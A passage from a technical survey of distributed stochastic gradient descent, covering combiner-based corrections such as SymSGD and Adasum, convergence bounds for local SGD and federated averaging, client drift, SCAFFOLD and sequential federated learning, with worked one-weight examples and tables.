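where I is the identity matrix and each Hessian is taken at the weights where the worker took that step. If the starting weights shift by a small amount Δ, the final weights shift by about CΔ. The corrected results then follow one after another:

corrected w_m = (worker m's own result) + C_m × (corrected w_{m−1} − w₀).

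In the example, the first worker ends at 1.8. The second ends at 2.6, and its combiner is 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The corrected result is 2.6 + 0.7 × (1.8 − 2) = 2.46, which exactly matches the sequential answer.

The combiner is exact for a quadratic loss, such as squared error in linear regression, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. Each SGD step multiplies the gap between two starting points by I − ηH, however large the gap is. In logistic regression, the Hessian changes with the weights, so the combiner is correct only to first order in Δ, and its error grows with the square of Δ. Combining more often reduces this error by keeping Δ small.

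The matrix is also very large. RCV1, a dataset in the SymSGD paper, has 47,153 features, so a full combiner would have about 2.2 billion entries. SymSGD instead multiplies the combiner C by a random matrix A with only k columns (between 7 and 15 in the experiments), scaled so that A times its transpose Aᵀ equals the identity on average. Each worker stores the much smaller product CA, and the estimate CAAᵀΔ equals CΔ on average.

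The projected estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. At a small learning rate, C is close to the identity, so projecting all of C means estimating a part that is already known. By the paper's variance formula, projecting all 47,153 features onto 15 columns would give a typical error of around 56 times the length of Δ. Maleki and colleagues therefore project only C − I and add Δ back exactly. For linear models, each example raises the rank of C − I by at most one, so there is little to estimate when the block of examples is short.

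On a machine with 16 cores, SymSGD ran 8.3 to 11 times as fast as an optimized sequential program and, on average, about 2.25 times as fast as Hogwild!, a method in which cores update shared weights without waiting for one another. The chosen settings matched the sequential accuracy score to four digits on six datasets, but not necessarily the sequential weights. The fastest version used combiners only for features that appear in at least 10% of examples and updated the others asynchronously, so its exact result depends on the timing of the cores.

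### Cheaper combiners

Word embeddings have too many parameters for a full combiner, so Gill, Musuvathi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training of Embeddings using Graph Analytics*, approximate the Hessian from the gradient itself. For losses based on log-likelihood, H₂ is roughly proportional to g₂g₂ᵀ, a matrix that acts only along g₂. If the first step doesn't move along g₂, it hardly changes the second gradient. Their gradient combiner therefore removes from g₁ the part that lies along g₂ and adds the rest:

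GC(g₁, g₂) = g₁ + g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

This changes the first step so that the two steps are nearly independent. Even with a perfect Hessian approximation, the result would come from a different sequence of steps than the one ordinary sequential SGD takes.

On 32 machines, the combiner's total accuracy on word-relation tests nonetheless stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the single-machine program on three text collections, while averaging lost between 5.2 and 9.3 points. Multiplying the learning rate by 32 to make up for the averaging reduced accuracy to zero, a practical example of the overshoot described above. Training ran about 12 times as fast as on one machine. To maintain accuracy, Gill and colleagues had to increase the number of exchanges roughly in proportion to the number of machines.

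Adasum, short for adaptive sum, extends the idea to deep networks. Maleki, Musuvathi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Distributed Training with Adaptive Summation*, average the combined gradients for the two possible orders:

Adasum(g₁, g₂) = (1 − g₁ · g₂ / 2‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − g₁ · g₂ / 2‖g₂‖²) g₂.

Adasum combines two gradients into their sum if they are orthogonal and their average if they are parallel. The team found that gradients from different workers mostly start out parallel and soon become close to orthogonal, so Adasum takes smaller steps early in training and larger ones later. With more than two workers, Adasum combines gradients in pairs and then combines the results. The pairing affects the outcome, so the record of an Adasum run has to include it.

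To test the approximation directly, the team trained LeNet-5, an image model small enough to compute its exact Hessian, on 64 workers. After each exchange, they compared Adasum and the plain sum with a sequential estimate that used this Hessian, and Adasum had the smaller error. Larger runs compared how much training each method needed. With 16,000 examples per exchange, the image model ResNet-50 reached its target accuracy in 69 passes over the data with Adasum but had not reached it after 120 with the plain sum. The language model BERT-Large needed 20% fewer steps with Adasum than with the same optimizer alone.

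On the one-weight example, Adasum ends at 2.20, further from both sequential answers than the plain sum. This is because all gradients of a single weight are parallel, and Adasum averages parallel gradients. The gradient combiner keeps only g₂ and ends at 2.60. Neither formula contains the learning rate η, although the true correction shrinks as η does. Adasum's derivation assumes that η is the best possible step size for the second loss. When η is much smaller than that, Adasum removes overlap that sequential steps would have kept. Its success on large models therefore suggests that it is a good training method, but is only weak evidence that it reproduces sequential weights.

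### What exact recovery would require

For a model with d weights, the extra information that each worker would send along with its own weights is as follows.

| Extra information | Extra numbers per worker | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Sum, average or Adasum |
| Diagonal of the combiner | d | Ignores how one weight affects another's gradient |
| Random projection | kd | First-order on average, with random error |
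| Full combiner | d² | Exact for quadratic losses, first-order otherwise |

For the 2.4-billion-parameter models that Charles and colleagues trained, d² is about 5.8 × 10¹⁸, so each worker's combiner would take up more than 11 exabytes at two bytes per number. AdamW also stores two numbers per weight as optimizer state. The combiner would have to cover these too, and could then have nine times as many entries.

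A random projection is small enough to send, but C − I is guaranteed to have few dimensions only for linear models. The Hessian of a deep network doesn't have that simple form, and after hundreds of local steps Δ is no longer small. According to the 2020 Adasum paper, the SymSGD approach is unlikely to scale to deep networks.

Diagonal corrections are practical to compute, and several recent methods apply them or similar corrections to updates that arrive late. In *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (2026), each worker estimates the diagonal from squared gradients, sums it over its local steps and sends it with its update. *Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (2025) applies a similar first-order correction to DiLoCo-style training. These corrections are meant to improve training rather than recover the sequential steps exactly,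 and *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) lists an early version as unstable at long delays, with limited gains in local SGD.

Picard iteration can also reach the exact answer, and it doesn't need a Hessian. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the method for sequential computations in general. Applied to SGD, it starts with a guess for the weights at every step, computes all the gradients in parallel at those weights, adds them up to get a new path, and repeats. In the example, the first pass gives 2.40 and the second gives 2.46. The method always reaches the sequential path within as many passes as there are steps. For the 4,000 steps in one DiLoCo round, the worst case is 4,000 passes of 4,000 gradients each, far more work than taking the steps in order.

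The remaining option is to apply the combiner without storing it. A program can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector from the difference between two nearby gradients, so the second worker could wait for Δ and multiply it by one factor of C at a time. That takes K products, each requiring at least one extra gradient. With the same amount of computation or less, the worker could repeat its K steps from the first worker's final weights, which is sequential training.

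## Bound the loss gap when all workers draw on the same data

Optimization theory can bound how far the model's loss ends above the lowest possible loss, even though no short formula predicts the weights that result from many rounds of model averaging. The bounds are tightest when all workers draw random examples from the same source, for instance when a trainer shuffles one dataset and splits it among them. If the workers have different kinds of data, the bounds need extra terms.

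### The quantities in the bounds

Let F(w) be the expected loss at weights w, F* its lowest value and w* the weights that reach it. The bounds depend on a few properties of the problem:

- **Smoothness L.** Moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. L is the largest curvature anywhere on the loss surface.
- **Convexity.** A straight line between two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface, so there are no separate valleys.
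- **Strong convexity μ.** The curvature is at least μ in every direction, so the loss at distance r from w* is at least ½μr² above F*.
- **Gradient noise σ².** This is a limit on the average squared distance between a minibatch gradient and the gradient of F.
- **Starting distance D.** This is the distance from the initial weights to w*.

Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks don't. In the one-weight example of the previous section, the average of the two losses has curvature 2 everywhere, so L and μ are both 2.

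### One average at the end

The earliest results concern one-shot averaging, where R = 1. Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues (2010), in *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, let each of M workers run SGD at the same constant learning rate and average the results once. For a strongly convex loss and enough steps, they prove that the expected loss gap is at most

8ηG²√L / √(Mμ) + 8ηG²L / (Mμ) + 2ηG²,

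where G limits how steeply the loss on one example can rise. The first two terms shrink as M grows, but the third doesn't. At a constant learning rate, each worker's weights end up wandering around a point that is generally not w*. Extra workers locate that point more precisely without moving it closer to w*. Once M exceeds about L/μ, the third term dominates, and only a smaller learning rate with more steps can reduce it. In the team's tests on data from an email system, going from 1 machine to 10 helped much more than going from 10 to 100.

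A smaller learning rate doesn't remove every bias. *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization* (Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright, 2012) studies workers that each find the exact minimum on their own share of the data. It gives an example with two kinds of data point. The first kind has loss w² − w, and the second has loss w² + w when w is negative and w otherwise. If the two kinds are equally common, the average loss is lowest at w = 0. Suppose the first kind makes up 60% of one worker's share and 40% of another's. Their minima are at 0.167 and −0.1, which average to 0.033, while the minimum on the pooled data is exactly 0. The loss is flatter on the positive side, so an imbalance of the same size moves the minimum further in that direction. Averaging can't cancel this bias because every worker has it.

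The example is extreme because the curvature jumps at w = 0. If the curvature changes smoothly, Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright show that the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and w* is of order

1/N + 1/n²,

where N is the total number of examples and n = N/M is each worker's share. One machine with all the data would achieve the first term, and the second is the squared bias. With a million examples and 100 workers, the terms are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, so splitting the data costs almost nothing. With 10,000 workers the bias term is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the first term. The two are equal at 1,000 workers, the square root of N.

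The workers can estimate the bias and subtract most of it. Each worker solves its problem again on a random fraction r of its data, which makes the bias about 1/r times as large. The combination (first average − r × second average) / (1 − r) cancels the leading part of the bias, and the second term falls to 1/n³. For workers that run SGD instead of finding exact minima, the proven bias term is 1/n^1.5, which equals 1/N at 100 workers in the example above. The paper leaves open whether a similar correction works for SGD.

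These results require the gradient to be nearly linear close to the optimum, and *Communication-efficient SGD* (2021) bases its proof for one-shot averaging on that approximation. They also require enough curvature, because each worker needs a larger share of the data as the curvature μ shrinks. *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method* (Shamir, Srebro and Zhang, 2013) proves that the one-shot average can be much worse than the minimum found on all the data.

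### Averaging more often

Averaging more often doesn't always help. Zhang, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel SGD*, point out that if every example has a quadratic loss with the same Hessian, the averaging schedule makes no difference. The gradient is then linear in the weights, so the average of the workers' gradients equals the gradient at their average weights. One-shot averaging and averaging at every step therefore end at the same weights, provided each worker uses the same examples in the same order under both schedules.

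For other convex losses, the benefit of frequent averaging depends on how the gradient noise varies. Zhang, De Sa and colleagues replace the usual fixed limit on the noise, σ², with σ² + β²‖w − w*‖², so the noise grows with distance from the optimum w*. Averaging early brings the weights closer to w*, which reduces the noise in every later step. For a one-weight quadratic loss with curvature 1, learning rate 0.1, β² = 10 and 8 workers, their formula gives about half as much variance in the final average if the workers average at every step rather than once at the end. On real regression data, frequent averaging helped most where they had measured noise growing fastest with distance.

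Non-convex losses create a more serious problem, because workers can settle in different minima. The paper's test case is the loss (w² − 1)², which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. If half the workers reach each minimum, their average is 0, where the loss is 1. With 24 workers taking 10,000 steps each, one-shot averaging gave a loss of 0.922. Averaging after one step in 1,000 lowered the loss to 0.274, and averaging after one step in 10 lowered it to 0.011. When four workers trained a small image network, the one-shot average was typically worse than the worst single worker's model, while averaging every 10 steps produced a better model than the best single worker's.

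### The three parts of the convex bound

*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) shows that M workers can take several local steps between averagings and still reach a given loss in about 1/M as many steps as one worker. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded gradients. It also requires the number of local steps between averagings, K, to be at most of order √(T/M), where T = KR is the number of steps per worker and R is the number of averagings. For 8 workers and 10,000 steps each, √(T/M) is about 35. The result holds for large T, ignores constants and doesn't cover one-shot averaging.

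Stich's proof follows the average of the workers' weights at every step, even between rounds, when no machine computes it. This average moves almost as it would under gradient averaging, except that each worker evaluates its gradient at its own weights instead of at the average. The error therefore depends on how far apart the workers' weights are.

Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, write the argument as a single inequality. If d_t is the distance from the average weights to w* after t steps, then in expectation

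loss gap at step t ≤ (d_t² − d_{t+1}²)/η + 3ησ²/M + 2L × (mean squared distance of the workers from their average).

Adding this up over all KR steps cancels the intermediate distances, which leaves at most D² from the first term. When the workers share their data, their mean squared distance from the average is at most of order η²Kσ². Dividing by the number of steps and dropping constants gives a bound on the mean gap:

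D²/(ηKR) + ησ²/M + Lη²Kσ².

The first part is optimization error, which remains because the weights take time to move from their initial values to the optimum. The second is noise, which averaging over M workers reduces. The third is drift, the error added when the workers' weights diverge between averagings. A larger learning rate reduces the first part and increases the other two.

The size of the drift part depends on a detail of the proof. Stich's limit on the workers' squared distance from their average grows with K², as if every local step pushed a worker in the same direction. Woodworth and colleagues replaced K² with K because noise in random directions partly cancels, just as a random walk of K steps typically covers a distance of √K. They then chose the best constant learning rate and proved the following bound for smooth, convex losses:

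E[F(ŵ) − F*] ≤ c × the smaller of

(a) LD²/(KR) + σD/√(MKR) + (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) R^(2/3))

(b) LD²/(KR) + σD/√(KR).

Here E is the average over the random choice of examples, ŵ is an average of the weights over the whole run, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The three terms of (a) are again optimization, noise and drift. The fractional exponents in the drift term come from choosing η so that D²/(ηKR) equals Lη²Kσ². Expression (b) is the guarantee for one worker running alone. The bound includes it because averaging can't worsen that guarantee when the loss is convex.

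Now set L = σ = D = 1, with M = 8 workers and K = R = 100. Each worker takes 10,000 steps, and together they compute 80,000 gradients. The guarantees, without their constants, are:

| Procedure | Guarantee | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential SGD, 80,000 small steps | LD²/(MKR) + σD/√(MKR) | 0.0035 |
| Gradient averaging, 10,000 steps | LD²/(KR) + σD/√(MKR) | 0.0036 |
| Minibatch SGD, 100 steps | LD²/R + σD/√(MKR) | 0.0135 |
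| Model averaging, expression (a) | 0.0001 + 0.0035 + 0.0100 | 0.0136 |
| Model averaging, expression (b) | 0.0001 + 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The guarantee for model averaging is the smaller of the last two values, 0.0101, which is about 2.8 times the guarantee for sequential SGD with the same number of gradients. It comes from (b), so in this setting the theorem guarantees no improvement over one worker running without the other seven. If the workers average ten times as often, with K = 10 and R = 1,000, the drift term falls to 0.0046 and expression (a) falls to 0.0083, now smaller than (b). Each formula omits its own constant, so the values show how the guarantees scale but don't predict the losses of actual runs.

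The table also shows when model averaging has a better guarantee than minibatch SGD, which uses all MK gradients of a round for one precise step. With L = σ = D = 1, the drift term is smaller than minibatch SGD's optimization term, 1/R, when K is greater than R. At K = R = 100, both are 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues compared the two methods on a logistic regression problem with 50,000 data points. Model averaging did worse at K = 5, improved at K = 40 and was far better at K = 200.

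### Why the drift part remains

For quadratic losses, the drift term disappears, again because the average of the workers' gradients equals the gradient at their average model, at least in expectation. Woodworth and colleagues prove that model averaging then has the same guarantee as KR sequential steps with the noise variance divided by M. In the example, that guarantee is 0.0036 instead of 0.0101.

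When the loss has uneven curvature, the averaged model can drift from the optimum after two local steps, even with infinitely many workers. Suppose the loss is ½w² for positive w and ¼w² for negative w, and every worker starts at the minimum, w = 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and each gradient includes noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. After one step, half of the workers are at 0.1 and half at −0.1. On the second step, the slope moves the first group back toward 0 by 0.01 but the second group by only 0.005. The noise in that step averages out, so the mean position is (0.09 − 0.095)/2 = −0.0025. Gradient averaging would have kept the model at 0.

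Glasgow, Yuan and Ma (2021), in *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective*, call this effect iterate bias. They use a loss of the same shape to prove a lower bound: for any given L, σ, D, M, R and K ≥ 2, there is a convex problem on which model averaging has an expected gap of at least a constant times

LD²/(KR) + σD/√(MKR) + the smaller of σD/√(KR) and (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) R^(2/3)),

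whatever constant learning rate the trainer uses. Apart from constants, this is the same as the upper bound of Woodworth and colleagues. A better proof therefore can't remove the drift term without stronger assumptions. Patel and colleagues still listed this pair of bounds as the settled answer for shared data in 2026, and their new results concern workers with different data.

Glasgow and colleagues note that choosing the better of minibatch SGD and a single worker always gives a worst-case guarantee at least as good as model averaging's, up to constants. They acknowledge that this doesn't match model averaging's efficiency in practice, and suggest that the sudden change of curvature in their worst case may be unrepresentative. If a constant Q limits how fast the Hessian changes, the bias after k local steps is at most of order η³k²Qσ², compared with η²k^1.5Lσ without that assumption. With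 η = 0.01, k = 100 and the other quantities equal to 1, the assumption lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.01. When Q = 0, the loss is quadratic and there is no bias.

The lower bound applies only to runs with an outer learning rate of 1, so it doesn't cover DiLoCo. Glasgow and colleagues knew of no proof that a different outer learning rate could beat the better of plain model averaging and minibatch SGD.

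They also prove a bound for non-convex losses, but on the squared length of the gradient instead of the loss gap. It assumes bounded gradients and a limited rate of change in the Hessian. A small gradient means the loss surface is nearly level at those weights, which can happen at a poor local minimum or on a plateau far above F*.

### From a loss gap to a distance between weights

A checker who compares weights needs a bound on distance. Strong convexity provides one. It states that for any two points v and w,

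F(w) ≥ F(v) + ∇F(v) · (w − v) + (μ/2)‖w − v‖².

At v = w* the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. Rearranging gives

‖w − w*‖² ≤ 2(F(w) − F*)/μ.

Woodworth and colleagues have a separate bound for strongly convex losses, which uses a learning rate that decreases during the run. For the same example with μ = 0.1, again without constants, the bound on the loss gap is 0.00082. The squared distance to w* is then at most 2 × 0.00082/0.1 = 0.016, so the weights end within about 0.13 of the optimum after starting at a distance of 1. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves separate theorems for distance and loss in the strongly convex case instead of using this conversion.

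The conversion becomes useless when μ is small. With μ = 0.0001, a loss gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the weights are within a distance of 14 of w*, even though they started at a distance of 1.

That step isn't available for neural networks, because very different weights can give the same loss, for example when two hidden units swap places. Minima can also form a continuous curve. One example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. Its error is zero whenever ab = 1, including at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. The loss is flat along this curve, so the inequality fails for every positive μ, even between neighbouring minima.

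### Two bounds are not two runs

The upper bounds of Stich and of Woodworth and colleagues apply to the expected loss gap, an average over many possible runs, so a single run can do worse. Because the gap is never negative, at most one run in ten can have a gap of more than ten times the expected value, which is still a loose limit. The bounds also usually apply to ŵ, the average over the whole run, whereas a trainer normally delivers the final weights. The learning rate that gives the best bound depends on L, σ and D, and a real trainer may have used a different one.

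Comparing two guarantees is weaker still, because each is an upper bound that allows any gap from zero up to its value. In the table, the bound for minibatch SGD and expression (a) for model averaging differ by only 0.0001, although minibatch SGD updates the weights 100 times and model averaging updates each worker's weights 10,000 times. If the omitted constants were all 1, the guarantees for sequential SGD and model averaging would differ by 0.0066, but their expected gaps could be equal or differ by as much as 0.0101.

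Woodworth and colleagues give the same warning about their quadratic theorem. Its guarantee depends only on the product KR, so 100 rounds of 100 steps and 10 rounds of 1,000 steps have the same bound, but the two schedules generally produce different weights on a particular problem. The same-Hessian case of Zhang, De Sa and colleagues is an exception because its proof compares the runs step by step on the same examples. For other losses, bounding the distance between two particular runs requires the same kind of proof.

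## Bound the gap when each worker holds different data

When workers hold different data, model averaging can converge to weights that are not optimal for the pooled data, and further rounds don't correct the error. The error appears even if every worker computes exact gradients on all of its own data, so noise is not the cause.

### Client drift

Suppose worker i has the loss ½a_i(w − b_i)², with curvature a_i and optimum b_i. Worker A has curvature 1 and optimum 0, and worker B has curvature 3 and optimum 4. These are the two losses from the earlier one-weight example, now on separate workers. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 3.

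Suppose both workers start at 3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and K = 10. Their gradients are 3 and −3, so gradient averaging would leave the model at 3. In model averaging, the first local step takes A to 2.7 and B to 3.3, which still average to 3. But their gradients are now 2.7 and −2.1, which no longer cancel. After ten steps A is at 1.05 and B at 3.97, and the average is 2.51. By then B has almost reached its own optimum and nearly stopped moving, while A is still moving.

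Client drift is the movement of each worker's weights toward the optimum for its own data between averagings. It matters here because the workers' losses have different curvatures, so the drift doesn't cancel in the average.

### Where model averaging settles

Each local step multiplies a worker's distance from its optimum by 1 − ηa_i. After K steps from shared weights w, worker i is therefore at

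b_i + (1 − ηa_i)^K (w − b_i) = w + c_i(b_i − w), where c_i = 1 − (1 − ηa_i)^K.

The number c_i is the fraction of the way to b_i that the worker covers in one round. Averaging leaves w unchanged when the average of c_i(b_i − w) is zero, so the limit is

w∞ = (Σ c_i b_i) / (Σ c_i).

The true optimum has the same form, with a_i in place of c_i. With K = 1, c_i = ηa_i, so the limit equals the true optimum. As K grows, every c_i approaches 1 and the limit approaches the plain average of the workers' optima, which is 2 in the example. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for models with many weights, where a_i and c_i become matrices.

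Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 minus the average of the c_i, which gives the speed as well:

| Learning rate η | Local steps K | Limit | Rounds to remove 99% of the distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.00 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.91 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.39 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.93 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.40 | 3 |

Using fewer local steps or a smaller learning rate brings the limit closer to 3, but training then takes more rounds. The limit depends mostly on the product ηK. Dividing the learning rate by 10 and multiplying K by 10 changes the limit only from 2.39 to 2.40.

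For small ηK, the shift away from the true optimum is about

½η(K − 1) × avg(a_i g_i) / avg(a_i),

where g_i is worker i's gradient at the true optimum. For η = 0.01 and K = 10 this gives −0.0675, and the exact shift is −0.068. Because the g_i sum to zero, the shift vanishes if all workers have the same curvature, however far apart their optima are. It also vanishes if every g_i is zero, which means that the workers share an optimum.

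*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between convergence speed and accuracy. It shows that, for quadratic losses, a round of local steps is equivalent, on average, to one step on a different "surrogate" loss. The surrogate has more even curvature than the true loss, so training converges in fewer rounds, but its minimum is at a different point. Adding momentum to the outer optimizer speeds up convergence without changing the surrogate, so training still converges to the same point. The analysis assumes that workers run plain SGD, so it may not apply to DiLoCo, whose workers run AdamW.

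The trade-off suggests starting with long rounds and finishing with more accurate ones. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, propose an automatic way to lower the workers' learning rate during training. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues discuss a sharper change, switching from model averaging to one exact step per round near the end. In the example, after a switch at 2.39, each exchange would remove a fifth of the remaining error. Both remedies change the computation partway through, so the trainer has to declare η and K for every round.

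### Measuring how much the data differ

The shift depends on both the gradients at the optimum and the spread of curvatures. Theorists measure these separately. Let F_m be worker m's expected loss and F the average over workers.

| Measure | What it limits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ζ* | Root-mean-square length of ∇F_m at the pooled optimum w* | 3 |
| ζ | Root-mean-square length of ∇F_m − ∇F, at every possible w | None is large enough |
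| τ | How fast ∇F_m − ∇F can change as the weights move | 1 |
| Radius of optima | Size of a ball that contains every worker's optimum | 2 |

No finite ζ works in the example because A's gradient differs from the average gradient by 6 − w, which grows without limit. More generally, Patel, Glasgow and colleagues prove that for quadratic losses, ζ can be finite only if all workers have the same Hessian. The workers' gradients can then differ only by a constant. Without noise, the workers can remove that difference by exchanging gradients once at the start and adding a fixed correction to every later step.

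The paper that introduced SCAFFOLD, a method described below, used a looser condition that allows the workers' gradients to grow in proportion to the average gradient. The example satisfies this condition because the mean squared gradient of the two workers is at most 12 + 2‖∇F(w)‖². But according to Patel and colleagues, the paper could not show that model averaging beats minibatch SGD under this condition.

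In linear regression, the curvature of each worker's loss depends only on its inputs, so τ measures how much the inputs differ between workers. The optimum depends on the relation between inputs and labels, so the distance between optima measures how much that relation differs. For example, two hospitals with different patients but the same link between symptoms and disease would have a large τ but a shared optimum, so model averaging would have no shift.

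### Each measure permits a different bound

A shared optimum removes the shift but doesn't guarantee fast training. In an example from the 2024 paper, a model has two weights, and each worker's loss depends on a different one. Both losses are zero at the same point, so ζ* = 0. Even with unlimited local steps, each worker corrects only its own weight, so averaging halves the remaining distance each round. After 10 rounds, 1/1,024 of the original distance is left.

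An outer learning rate of 2 would solve that problem in one round. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues therefore construct harder problems on which the loss gap is at least of order LD²/R for any K and any inner and outer learning rates, even though the workers share an optimum and have no noise. As before, L is the smoothness and D is the starting distance from w*. Because of this lower bound, a bound that uses only ζ* can't guarantee that extra local steps help.

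The guarantees for convex losses that Patel and colleagues collected in 2026 depend on which measures have known limits. The table omits constants and the two terms for gradient noise and noise-driven drift, which all three bounds share with the case of identical data. Its values assume L = D = 1, K = R = 100, ζ* = ζ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01.

| Known limits | Remaining terms of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
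| ζ* | LD²/R + (Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3) / R^(2/3) | 0.0200 |
| ζ* and τ | LD²/(KR) + (Lτ²)^(1/3)D² / R^(2/3) + (Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3) / R^(2/3) | 0.0123 |
| ζ | LD²/(KR) + (Lζ²D⁴)^(1/3) / R^(2/3) | 0.0101 |

Koloskova and colleagues proved the bound in the top row in 2020, and the 2024 paper showed that it can't be improved. Woodworth, Patel and Srebro proved the bound in the bottom row, also in 2020. It was the first to show an advantage for model averaging over minibatch SGD when workers hold different data, but it relies on the restrictive ζ.

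The result in the middle row took longer to prove. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that local steps would help if τ and ζ* were both small. A 2025 paper confirmed this for strongly convex losses, and the 2026 paper extended it to convex losses in general. The proof uses the fact that at a distance r from w*, the workers' gradients disagree by at most about ζ* + τr. With a suitable learning rate, the average model stays within a distance of order D from w*, so the gradients disagree by at most about ζ* + τD at the points it reaches. The proof therefore doesn't need a bound on the disagreement that holds everywhere.

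The workers' mean squared distance from their average is then at most of order

η²K²(ζ* + τD)² + η²Kσ².

The part of the gap caused by noise grows linearly with K, as it does when workers share the same data. The part caused by differences in data grows with K², because those differences push a given worker in the same direction at every step.

Minibatch SGD is still the safe choice under these bounds, because its workers compute every gradient at the shared weights and its guarantee is therefore the same however the data are split. With M = 8 and σ = 1, that guarantee is 0.0135, the same as the two noise terms alone in the bounds for model averaging. Model averaging has the better guarantee only if K is large, τ is well below L/√R, ζ* is well below LD/√R and σ is well below LD√(K/R). *What Makes Local Updates Effective* reports that a small τ also matters for non-convex losses, but its guarantee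 there is for a modified method that reduces gradient noise, not for plain model averaging.

Federated averaging has another source of error when only some workers take part in each round. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) proves that the method still converges to a point with zero gradient on non-convex losses, without assuming a limit on how much the workers' gradients differ. The error from sampling S of n workers includes the factor (n − S)/(n − 1), which is zero if everyone takes part and 0.91 for 10 workers out of 100. Taking more local steps doesn't amplify this error. To repeat such a run, a checker needs to know which workers took part in each round.

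### Correcting the drift: SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the local steps so that the workers' pulls cancel. Each worker m keeps an estimate c_m of its own gradient at the shared weights, called a control variate, and all workers know the average c of these estimates. In a local step, the worker replaces its gradient g_m with

g_m − c_m + c.

Subtracting c_m and adding c replaces the worker's own direction with the common one. In the example at w = 3, the estimates are 3 and −3, which average to 0, so both corrected gradients are zero and neither worker moves. From w = 2, one round of ten corrected steps ends at 2.98 if the workers compute fresh estimates at the start of the round. Ordinary model averaging would end that round at 2.32 and settle at 2.39 over later rounds.

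In *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, Wang (2026) distinguishes such corrections, which preserve the true optimum, from methods that only reduce the drift. FedProx, one of the latter, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared weights. In the settings Charles and Konečný examined, the penalty offered no better trade-off between speed and accuracy than ordinary local steps with a well-chosen K and learning rate.

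SCAFFOLD's correction adds to the state a checker needs. If the workers keep their estimates between rounds, a checkpoint needs M extra vectors, each the size of the model.

### Visiting the workers one after another

Sequential training on partitioned data can mean either that one machine draws each minibatch from a randomly chosen worker's data, or that the workers take turns training a single model for K steps each.

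With random draws there is no drift, because each step's expected gradient is that of the pooled loss. The differences between workers act as extra noise. For N steps, the standard guarantee that Patel and colleagues quote in 2026 is

L_max D²/N + (σ + ζ*)D/√N,

where L_max is the largest curvature on any worker. With N = 80,000, ζ* = 0.1 and the other quantities equal to 1, it is 0.0039, hardly more than the 0.0035 for identical data. The weak point is L_max. If one of eight workers has curvature 8 in some direction and the others have none, the average curvature is only 1, but the learning rate has to suit the worker with 8. The 2026 paper proves that the dependence on L_max can't be removed in general.

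Sequential federated learning, in which the model trains on each worker in turn, is the closest sequential counterpart to a round of model averaging. In the example with η = 0.1 and K = 10, the weight after each full pass settles at 3.93 if B comes last and at 1.37 if A comes last. Both are further from 3 than model averaging's 2.39, because training on the last worker undoes most of the effect of training on the first.

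That comparison puts the sequential method at a disadvantage because the sequential method takes twice as many successive steps per round. Sequential visits with η = 0.01 and model averaging with η = 0.02 both remove about a third of the remaining distance per round. With η = 0.02, model averaging settles at 2.86. If the visit order is random, the sequential weight keeps moving between 2.85 and 3.15, but its long-run mean is 3.00.

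The expansion in pairs of steps explains the better mean. At the true optimum, the effect of a worker's earlier steps on its own later ones nearly cancels the effect of one worker's steps on the other's, when averaged over both orders. Model averaging has no pairs that span workers, so nothing offsets the effects within each worker.

Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, proved that when workers hold different data, passing the model from one worker to the next has better convergence guarantees than training in parallel and averaging, whether all workers take part or only some. In their experiments, sequential training also did better when the data differed extremely between many small devices. Li and Lyu (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, added matching lower bounds for convex and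 strongly convex losses. They claim an advantage for sequential training only when the workers' data differ relatively strongly.

Like the bounds for shared data, these theorems compare guarantees rather than weights. In the example, one sequential result can be 3.15 while model averaging gives 2.86, on the same data and at about the same speed. A checker who used sequential visits as the reference for a parallel run would find a mismatch that more training doesn't remove.

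### What a checker could do with the bounds

A checker could try to use a bound on the limit point as a test: calculate how far an honest run may end from the pooled optimum, and reject anything further away. For quadratic losses and exact gradients, Wang gives the smallest bound that holds for every set of workers with given L, μ and ζ*. If η is at most 1/L, the shift is at most

ζ* (L − μχ) / (2μL√χ), where χ = (1 − (1 − ηL)^K) / (1 − (1 − ημ)^K).

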